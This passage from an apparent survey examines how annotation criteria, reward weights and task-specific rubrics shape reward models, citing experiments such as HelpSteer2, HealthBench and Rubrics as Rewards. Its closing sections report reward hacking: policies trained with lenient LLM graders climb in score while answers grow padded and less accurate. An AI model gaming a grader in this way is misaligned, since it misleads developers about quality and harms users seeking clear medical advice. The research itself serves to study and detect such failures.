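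Pairs of equal length show that accuracy matters, but not how much length matters when the lengths differ. A model that could measure both features would still give them equal weight, because the ten original pairs in which they conflict still split evenly. More conflicting pairs from the same annotators would only provide better evidence that these annotators choose by length half the time. To reduce the weight on length, the developer needs annotators who judge conflicting pairs by accuracy.

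Separate scores could also help. If annotators correctly score accuracy on its own, the shorter answer gets the higher accuracy score in all ten conflicting pairs. Length would still match the accuracy scores in the other 90, so the model could learn the difference only from those ten. And if annotators chose the longer answer because they believed it was more accurate, much as an assertive tone hides errors from them, their separate scores would repeat the mistake.

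*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking about individual features alongside each comparison. In its example, a forager prefers one mushroom for its color and shape, which may imply that weight doesn't matter to them. Similarly, an annotator who says they chose an answer for its accuracy provides information that the choice alone does not.

### Experiments that change only the question

Researchers can test how much the wording of a criterion matters by keeping the items the same and changing only what they ask. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues did this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and with online comments. For each of the four categories, they wrote a rule, such as a pet code for an apartment building, that prohibited three features.

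One group of workers saw no rule and only reported whether each of three features was present in an item. If a worker reported any of the three, the researchers counted that worker's response as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each group gave 20 labels to each of the 2,000 items per rule.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but answers to questions about features produced more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. A gap remained even when the feature group knew the purpose of the judgment, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

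Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they have to say that it breaks a rule, because a wrong accusation could hurt someone. Some of the gap may also come from accumulated errors. If workers wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, a harmless item has about a 14% chance of being counted as a violation, because one error is enough. However, people who judged violations directly also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so such errors probably aren't the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker because the form asked them to list features as reasons for their verdict, and someone who has just cleared an item has little reason to list any.

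The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on direct judgments of violations. The models trained on feature labels flagged too many items. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.12%.

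The test treated direct judgments as correct, which gave models trained on them an advantage. The experiment therefore shows that a model's judgments depend on which question its annotators answered, but not which question is better. It also used image classifiers and a small text model instead of reward models. The result still matters for chatbots, because a developer could ask annotators whether an answer gives a dose, omits a warning or makes an unverified claim, then use a formula to decide whether the answer breaks the company's policy. The resulting model may well be stricter than one trained on annotators' direct judgments of policy violations.

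*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions given to a language model annotator. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored answers from 0 to 9 under six versions of the prompt. The researchers turned each set of scores into the same number of preference pairs, trained a policy on each set of pairs using direct preference optimization, and averaged each policy's results on five tests.

| What the LLM annotator saw | Guidelines | Explained its scores | Average of five tests |
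|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | None | No | 43.45 |
| Two answers | None | No | 41.47 |
| Two answers | None | Yes | 41.75 |
| Two answers | General | No | 41.30 |
| Two answers | General | Yes | 41.23 |
| Two answers | Detailed, for each task | Yes | 40.33 |
| No preference training | – | – | 34.03 |

The simplest version trained the best policy, but most of its lead came from scoring one answer at a time, which is unrelated to guidelines. Changing only the guidelines had much smaller effects. Adding general guidelines lowered the average by 0.17 points without explanations and 0.52 with them, and replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered it by a further 0.90.

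He et al. conclude that fine-grained guidelines do harm, perhaps because a checklist narrows the annotator's judgment. Alternatively, these particular guidelines may have been poor, since language models wrote them.

The 0.90-point drop came entirely from MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where a language model grades the answers. On LiveBench and the Eurus suite, which consist largely of questions with checkable answers, the detailed guidelines did slightly better than the general ones. The graders on the other three tests may simply give higher scores to policies trained on another language model's overall judgments.

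The experiment isolates the effect of instructions fairly well, but it uses an unusual annotator, a language model. The model already has a detailed standard for a good answer before it receives any guidelines. A person in their first week on the job may have a vaguer standard and could benefit more from guidelines.

### Experiments that change several things at once

Liu, Zeng and colleagues studied human annotators instead, and trained reward models on their labels. They started with a reward model trained on a filtered set of existing preference pairs. The same annotators then labeled three more subsets of pairs under three setups, and the researchers added each subset to the training data in turn. The scores are averages over public tests of reward models.

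| Setup | Average score | Gain over the starting model | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | – | – |
| Annotators see only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They also see listed attributes and instructions | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| They follow the full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Annotators would have achieved 0.4 points of the 1.1-point gain without the attributes and instructions, which leaves 0.7 points for the attributes and instructions. Before the experiment, the researchers trained reward models on the three subsets to check that the subsets were similar, and the results differed by up to 0.6 points. Nearly all of the 0.7 points could come from which pairs were in each subset.

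The attributes also included more than criteria. For each pair, a language model wrote the type of task, how objective and how controversial the question was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. So even if the 0.7 points are real, it is unclear how much came from the stated criteria.

The full protocol improved the score by another 2.1 points, well beyond the differences between subsets. It required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code to check that it worked. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves. The most natural explanation is that annotators label answers better when they can check them. However, the protocol also contained principles and guidelines for different types of task, so some of the gain could come from better instructions. Practice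 may also have contributed, if annotators worked through the setups in this order.

Comparing four groups of annotators would separate these explanations. One group would get both the instructions and the tools, one only the instructions, one only the tools, and one neither. All four should label the same pairs, so that differences between subsets of pairs could not affect the result.

The tests also favor some improvements over others. Several of them include questions with correct answers, where search and running code are particularly useful. A better understanding of tact would do little to raise scores on these tests.

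NVIDIA's results for HelpSteer2 show a much larger difference, but the comparison does even less to isolate the effect of the criteria. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on four data sets, all starting from the Llama 3 70B base model. The table shows the percentage of pairs in RewardBench, another public test, for which each model preferred the better answer.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
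|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Original HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

The comparison with the original HelpSteer is the most informative about criteria because both data sets use the same five, and Wang and colleagues took most of HelpSteer2's guidelines from HelpSteer. The overall score rose by 22.7 points while the written criteria hardly changed.

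Almost everything else changed between the two datasets. The original prompts came from business tasks with long documents, while most of the new ones came from ordinary ChatGPT users. A single model wrote the original answers, whereas several generations of NVIDIA's models, an outside model and human writers produced the new ones. HelpSteer2 also had at least three annotators per answer instead of one, and far stricter filtering. The original data produced a slightly better reward model for ordinary chat, but the new data produced a better one for the harder chat, safety and reasoning questions.

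Anthropic's data differs from HelpSteer2 in its criteria, because Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. But it also has older answers and a different type of label, so the 14.9-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of detailed criteria.

RewardBench has also become less informative. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from around 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests. Their eight-billion-parameter model from 2025 scored 96.4, so HelpSteer2's 88.8 is no longer close to the best.

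Whether a better reward model produces a better policy also depends on whose standard defines "better". In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned Anthropic's 2022 data by asking GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better and dropping the pairs on which it split evenly. They then trained policies with four reward models of similar size. On the mixed test set, policies trained with more accurate reward models scored higher.

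But accuracy here meant agreement with GPT-4, and the top reward model, Starling-7B, was trained on GPT-4's preferences. On one set of helpfulness questions, a less accurate reward model produced the better policy. The study didn't vary the scoring criteria, and because it used only four reward models, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Separate scores and their weights

The weights in HelpSteer2's reward formula determine which answer gets the higher reward when the criteria conflict. In the ibuprofen example from section 2, answer A scored one point higher for helpfulness and B one point higher for correctness, so A's reward was 6.80 and B's was 6.95. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.65 to 0.85 would put A ahead, 7.60 to 7.55.

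A criterion's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation of the annotators' scores on that criterion estimates this influence better than the weight alone.

| Criterion | Weight | Standard deviation of scores | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
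| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but less than a third of its influence, because nearly every answer in the data is coherent.

Changing the weights would often make little difference. Helpfulness and correctness scores correlate so strongly in HelpSteer2 (0.943) that swapping their weights would give rewards that correlate with the original rewards at over 0.99. The ibuprofen case is an exception because the criteria favor different answers. Such cases could become more common as a policy trains, since it may find answers that raise one predicted score without raising the other.

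Two NVIDIA experiments show that weights can be only loosely connected to results. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on pairs in which the chosen answer was the one with the higher helpfulness score, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 0.603 to 0.632. They trained another policy from the same starting model by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, in which correctness counts most, and its TruthfulQA score fell to 0.563.

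Wang and colleagues credit the rise to the strong correlation between helpfulness and correctness. They suspect the fall happened because the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the fall doesn't show that the weights were wrong. But a large weight on correctness didn't guarantee a higher score on this test of truthfulness.

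Some of the benefit attributed to separate scores may also come from the data. Wang and colleagues expect the separate verbosity score to reduce length bias, but the correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters in an answer is only 0.08 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.20 in the original HelpSteer. A model trained on comparisons of these answers would probably also learn little length bias. Training two reward models on the same annotations, one on the five scores and one on comparisons derived from the helpfulness scores, would show how much the separate scores contribute.

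Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on RewardBench, so the weights describe well what scores highly on that benchmark, but they may not match how users would trade correctness against helpfulness.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections to reward models with several criteria. Annotators have to give many more ratings, which costs more and leaves more room for subjective differences. And a score labeled "correctness" is still a single number, so a developer can't see whether the model based it on the facts or on a confident tone.

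### Recovering what a data set rewards

A developer can also start from the labels and work out which features the raters preferred. Movva and colleagues did this for seven data sets, including Anthropic's 2022 data, PRISM, and votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder turns the difference into features, using 32 for each data set. It is trained so that only a few features are active at a time, about four for a typical pair, which makes each one easier to interpret. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much the feature changes an answer's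 chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

These features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six data sets.

Some annotators for Community Alignment, another of the seven data sets, explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features. But random inactive features also matched 33% of the time, so some of the descriptions must be quite broad.

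The table gives some of the features that Movva and colleagues found, with the change in an answer's win rate in percentage points.

| Data set | What people were asked to do | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Judge helpfulness and honesty, or harm | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (-14), going along with violent or illegal requests (-14) |
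| PRISM | Start a conversation guided by their values | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Refusing to give an opinion on controversial topics (-14) |
| Community Alignment | Start a conversation guided by their values | Practical steps instead of abstract advice (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (-34) |
| LMArena | Vote for the better answer | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (-31) |

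Some of these features fit the stated criteria. Direct advice is usually helpful, and Anthropic wanted its models to refuse violent requests. But a penalty for expressing uncertainty can conflict with honesty, which Anthropic also asked for, because the honest answer to some questions is "I don't know". Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on this data may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

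LMArena voters penalize refusals, which conflicts with what most developers want. When Movva and colleagues read the response pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an answer that contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction but measured different preferences. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies that deliberately expressed different values, so they differed mainly in content. An instruction can affect the reward model only through differences between the answers. For example, asking annotators to reward accuracy has no effect if both answers in every pair are equally accurate.

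The sustainability result shows how a reward model can learn something no annotator intended. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as in the center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Annotators were probably penalizing off-topic answers. A reward model trained on their choices might still mark down answers that mention sustainability, even when someone asks how to cut their home's energy use.

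The data sets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in Anthropic's data. Mixing these data sets pools different standards, as in the previous section, even if the instructions for each were clear.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because the numerical representation of an answer is unlikely to capture whether it is true. The method therefore can't show whether a data set rewards accuracy, which is a serious gap when judging whether annotators followed their instructions. The seven data sets also didn't include HelpSteer2. Applying the method to HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores would at least show whether annotators with a description for every score rewarded formatting less than LMArena's voters did.

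*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a different method, in which a language model proposes written principles that would explain the labels. Researchers then test whether a language model that follows these principles reproduces the annotators' choices. The principles read much like rating instructions, so a developer could compare them line by line with the real ones. Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that Inverse Constitutional AI missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena.

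### Changing what the reward model has learned

After finding an unwanted preference, a developer can correct the labels behind it. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 labels so that the refusal was preferred. They trained one small reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then tested both on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on safety rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on everything else changed by no more than the margin of error.

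Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing a single criterion for a reward model, because the prompts, answers and base model stayed the same. The researchers, not annotators, supplied the new labels, so the experiment shows what would happen if people applied a new rule perfectly to the selected pairs. Instructing annotators to favor safe refusals would probably have a weaker effect, since some would forget or disagree. The corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions.

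Other researchers make the features part of the reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives a model trained on Anthropic's data four extra inputs: the answer's length, signs of a refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. Zhang, Shi and colleagues instead place a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model and train it on ordinary comparisons. The reward is then a weighted sum:

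reward = strength of feature 1 × weight 1 + strength of feature 2 × weight 2 + ...

A developer can change one feature's weight without retraining the model, and answers that don't activate that feature keep the same reward. When the researchers adjusted the weights of some safety-related features, rewards changed substantially for the targeted answers and little for others. The method needs no separate ratings for each criterion.

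However, GPT-4o generates the feature names from examples, and a name may not capture what the examples have in common. One feature that raises the reward is labeled "calculations and programming". The examples that activate it include a sentence about reusable code and two mathematical solutions with boxed final answers. The feature might represent technical competence, or just the way technical answers usually look. The examples don't show that it responds to whether a calculation is correct.

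Developers can test what a feature or a whole reward model responds to by editing answers. For example, they could change one digit in a correct calculation and see whether the reward falls. They could then restore the digit, add a paragraph that repeats the explanation, and see whether the reward rises.

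## Rubrics written for a single task and their use as rewards

A task-specific rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. A developer can write it in advance, whereas editing answers to see what a reward model responds to is possible only after the model has been trained. During training, a language model, called the LLM grader, checks each of the policy's answers against the rubric, and its verdicts directly determine the reward. Developers mainly use this method for open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

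### Writing the items

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out four requirements for rubrics. The items should draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality (including common mistakes), and carry weights that reflect their importance. Each item should also make sense on its own, so that a grader can check it without specialist knowledge.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, adds that each item should test a single point. An item that asks for a warning about both stomach ulcers and kidney disease breaks this rule, because the grader has to decide how to score an answer that mentions only ulcers.

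In their project, several language models each draft a rubric and another prompt merges the drafts, which reduces the influence of any one model's mistakes. The models see the existing answer to a question only if it comes from a trustworthy source, because a wrong answer could become a required item. Each item gets a weight from 1 (helpful but not critical) to 3 (an error here makes the answer wrong).

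A reviewer can test a draft rubric by scoring a few answers whose quality is already clear. If a bad answer scores well, the rubric probably lacks an item or has a wrong weight.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual formula is:

reward = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen and paracetamol question has four items. An answer "meets" the last one by making the mistake it describes.

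| Item | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take both (the key fact) | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Warns people with ulcers or kidney disease | +3 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Cites a source that does not exist | -4 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 4/10 = 0.4 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Y wins although it never answers the question. If the developer cuts the penalty to -2, X wins with 0.6.

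Developers often set negative totals to zero, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics. An answer that contains only an invented source then gets the same reward as an empty one, so the penalty has no effect on the worst answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for avoiding a mistake and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. X then scores 8/14, or 0.57, and Y scores 9/14, or 0.64. The choice of formula usually makes no difference to training. Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and spread. Both formulas produce the same comparison unless the first has set a negative total to zero.

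A developer can also show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. This avoids fixed weights, but the developer can't see how much each item counted.

### A forerunner at OpenAI

OpenAI used a similar method for safety before rubrics written for single prompts became common. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the company's policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. The statements varied with the type of response the policy called for (a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or compliance) but not with the individual prompt.

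A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The researchers had a model write deliberately good and bad answers, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked those answers correctly.

One reason for the project was that annotators had filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking replies about self-harm, some favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting this in human data requires relabeling, whereas a developer can change a rule in minutes.

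The rule-based policy scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. It improved on the policy trained on human labels mainly by refusing fewer harmless requests. More precise instructions might have improved the human labels too, so this result doesn't show that people apply rules badly.

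The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand and found that their largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest.

### HealthBench and agreement on single items

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests chatbots on 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria, and 262 took part in the project. Researchers have since used it to test models and to supply rubrics for training.

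Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether answers met particular rubric items. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their agreement of about 78% therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38.

These verdicts cover 34 items that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer gives a clear emergency referral, not the thousands written for single conversations. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had two physicians check 911 items from its own rubrics. They agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. The kappa is higher despite the lower agreement because "met" and "not met" verdicts were about equally common.

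OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1, which scores "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by passing everything. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and according to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* reports a slightly less favorable result on 52 of the original cases: its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

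A grader that matches the physicians' level of agreement is good enough for ranking chatbots, but it may not be good enough for training one. Different physicians make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a single grader tends to repeat its mistakes. A policy scored by that grader thousands of times can learn to exploit them.

Differences in physicians' general leniency account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Training physicians to be more or less strict overall would therefore hardly help. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details to the prompt might help more than rewriting the items, although missing context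 and ambiguity also explain only about 3% of the variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to the individual case and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But that share also includes real differences between answers, since some meet a rubric item and others don't. The published rates suggest that disagreement between physicians about the same case makes up roughly 60% of the variation. The analysis also doesn't include repeated verdicts by the same physician, so it can't separate hard cases from careless readings.

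### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues created rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with an average of 7.5 items each. Language models wrote the items from reference answers. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

The best version scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy whose grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Using the same general rubric for every prompt worked less well, because items such as "is concise" miss what a particular question requires.

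A separate experiment shows where the gains came from. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the policy trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
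| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer without a rubric improved the score by 7.8 points. The best rubric improved on that stronger baseline by 4.2 points. Part of the reported gain therefore comes from information about the correct answer, and a rubric is one way to supply it.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench improvement could come from fitting answers to this grader. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result because each question has a known answer.

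The weights mattered little. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the items about mistakes left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the items about mistakes did not help because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes matter.

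### Experts, models and preferences as sources of rubrics

Training on model-written rubrics worked about as well in that experiment as training on human-written ones, even though the test used human-written rubrics, which should have favored training on human-written rubrics. But the models had reference answers when they wrote the rubrics. Without reference answers, rubrics from a seven-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%, and rubrics from a model ten times larger led to only 32.7%.

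Expert rubrics are expensive because each prompt needs its own. Lv and colleagues tried to avoid this expense by training a model to write rubrics, using experts' choices within 5,651 pairs of research reports. The model received a reward of +1 if its rubric ranked the two reports in the same order as most experts did and -1 if it didn't, plus smaller rewards for format and general quality.

The researchers then used several kinds of rubric to train a system that writes reports. The last column gives its score on a public test, where language models graded the reports.

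| Rubric | Ranks the experts' choice higher | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model that imitates GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model trained on experts' preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance at picking the preferred report, partly because the researchers had removed obviously weak reports, so the remaining two often differed in ways specific to the question. The preference-trained rubrics did best on both measures. The comparison didn't include rubrics written by experts for each question, so it doesn't show how much quality is lost by using the cheaper method.

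Pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of the reports (Fleiss' kappa, the version for several annotators, was 0.43). Lv and colleagues call this agreement rate a practical upper bound and conclude that 65.7% is close to the best possible. That is true only if many of the comparisons were toss-ups. If the experts made independent mistakes, the majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, and a perfect rubric would match it that often.

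*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to build a test of reward models in law. People with legal training wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Fixed rules or a language model then scored answers, and the researchers paired answers whose scores clearly differed. Annotators checked each pair, and the final 1,331 include only those where they agreed with the automatic verdict.

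In an additional blind check on about 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time and with the automatic verdict 79.9% of the time. The researchers credit the rubrics for this agreement, but they had also excluded close pairs and did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs without a rubric.

Huang and colleagues also asked language models to write their own rubric before comparing two answers. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for four of the five models, rising for some and falling for others, while Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that these rubrics focused on general qualities such as clarity and missed the legal issues. Giving the models a reference answer raised accuracy for all five, by 2.8 to 8.3 points.

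People also find it difficult to write criteria. The test in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote their own criteria for each prompt, and three of them then judged which of two outputs was better by a given criterion, so the winner could change with the criterion.

Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then a further 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. The annotators were three doctoral students in computer science who had detailed guidelines. A developer who checks only agreement would miss the more common problem, since badly written criteria ruled out more items than disagreement about applying valid ones.

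### Bad items and bad verdicts

The sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published contain several of the problems to look for. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the patient's blood chemistry too quickly is dangerous.

The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's data, 5 for recommending 150 units, 4 for explaining why and 2 for interpreting a test result, for a total of 22. It deducts 1 point for ignoring the danger. A dangerous answer that calculates 780 units, shows every step and recommends giving the full amount can score 10/22, or 0.45, while a safe answer that recommends 150 units and explains why but skips the calculation scores 9/22, or 0.41.

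Double counting causes most of this, because a single calculation earns points under three items. The dangerous answer's score also depends on a lenient grader, since the arithmetic item also requires the adjusted dose. With the flatter weights used in training, the safe answer would score higher, at 0.49 to 0.45.

A sample science rubric has a different flaw. The question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric offered 4 of the 24 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that points out that immulcifiers don't exist could lose those points to one that treats them as real.

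The wording of a negative item can easily contradict its weight. The medical and science rubrics each have an item with a weight of -1, but the medical item describes a mistake, while the science item states that an answer "must not" make one. A program that applied the science item literally would take a point from every answer that avoided the mistake. In training, the researchers gave negative items positive weights, which works only if each item describes the good behavior.

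A vague rubric item leaves graders to decide what meets it. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test that compared two groups of physicians, many of the hardest cases involved plausible answers that only implied something important, such as when to go to hospital. If an answer says to watch for worsening symptoms, graders could disagree about whether it "explains when to seek urgent care", but they would have less room to disagree about whether it "says to call an ambulance if breathing becomes difficult".

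Graders make mistakes even when rubric items are clear. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. "Wrongly passed" is the share of all verdicts in which the grader accepted an item that the panel rejected.

| Grader | Medicine: agrees with panel | Medicine: wrongly passed | Science: agrees with panel | Science: wrongly passed |
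|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Wrongly passed items are especially harmful in training because they show the policy a cheaper way to earn the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

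grader's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Noise in the reward averages out, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, always rewards the same trait, so training can increase that trait step by step.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from grader error. They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the items that the grader had just begun to pass and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

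| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The shares could have risen without the policy exploiting the grader any faster, because errors make up more of what is new when real improvement slows and errors continue at the same rate. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was earning rewards for something other than better answers.

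The HealthBench results followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. This is a reason for caution about the earlier HealthBench gains from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which also relied on GPT-4o-mini.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only part of an item, for example by warning about ulcers when the item also required a warning about kidney disease. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer implied but never stated. In the other 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic without making the required point. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

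A better grader solved only part of the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, strong models still preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every item in these rubrics had a positive weight, so padding an answer could earn points but never lose them.

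*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and attributes it to how the formula adds up the items. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' shared items, which the researchers had not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The shared items measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

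The trained policy's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for that case. One item required the answer not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

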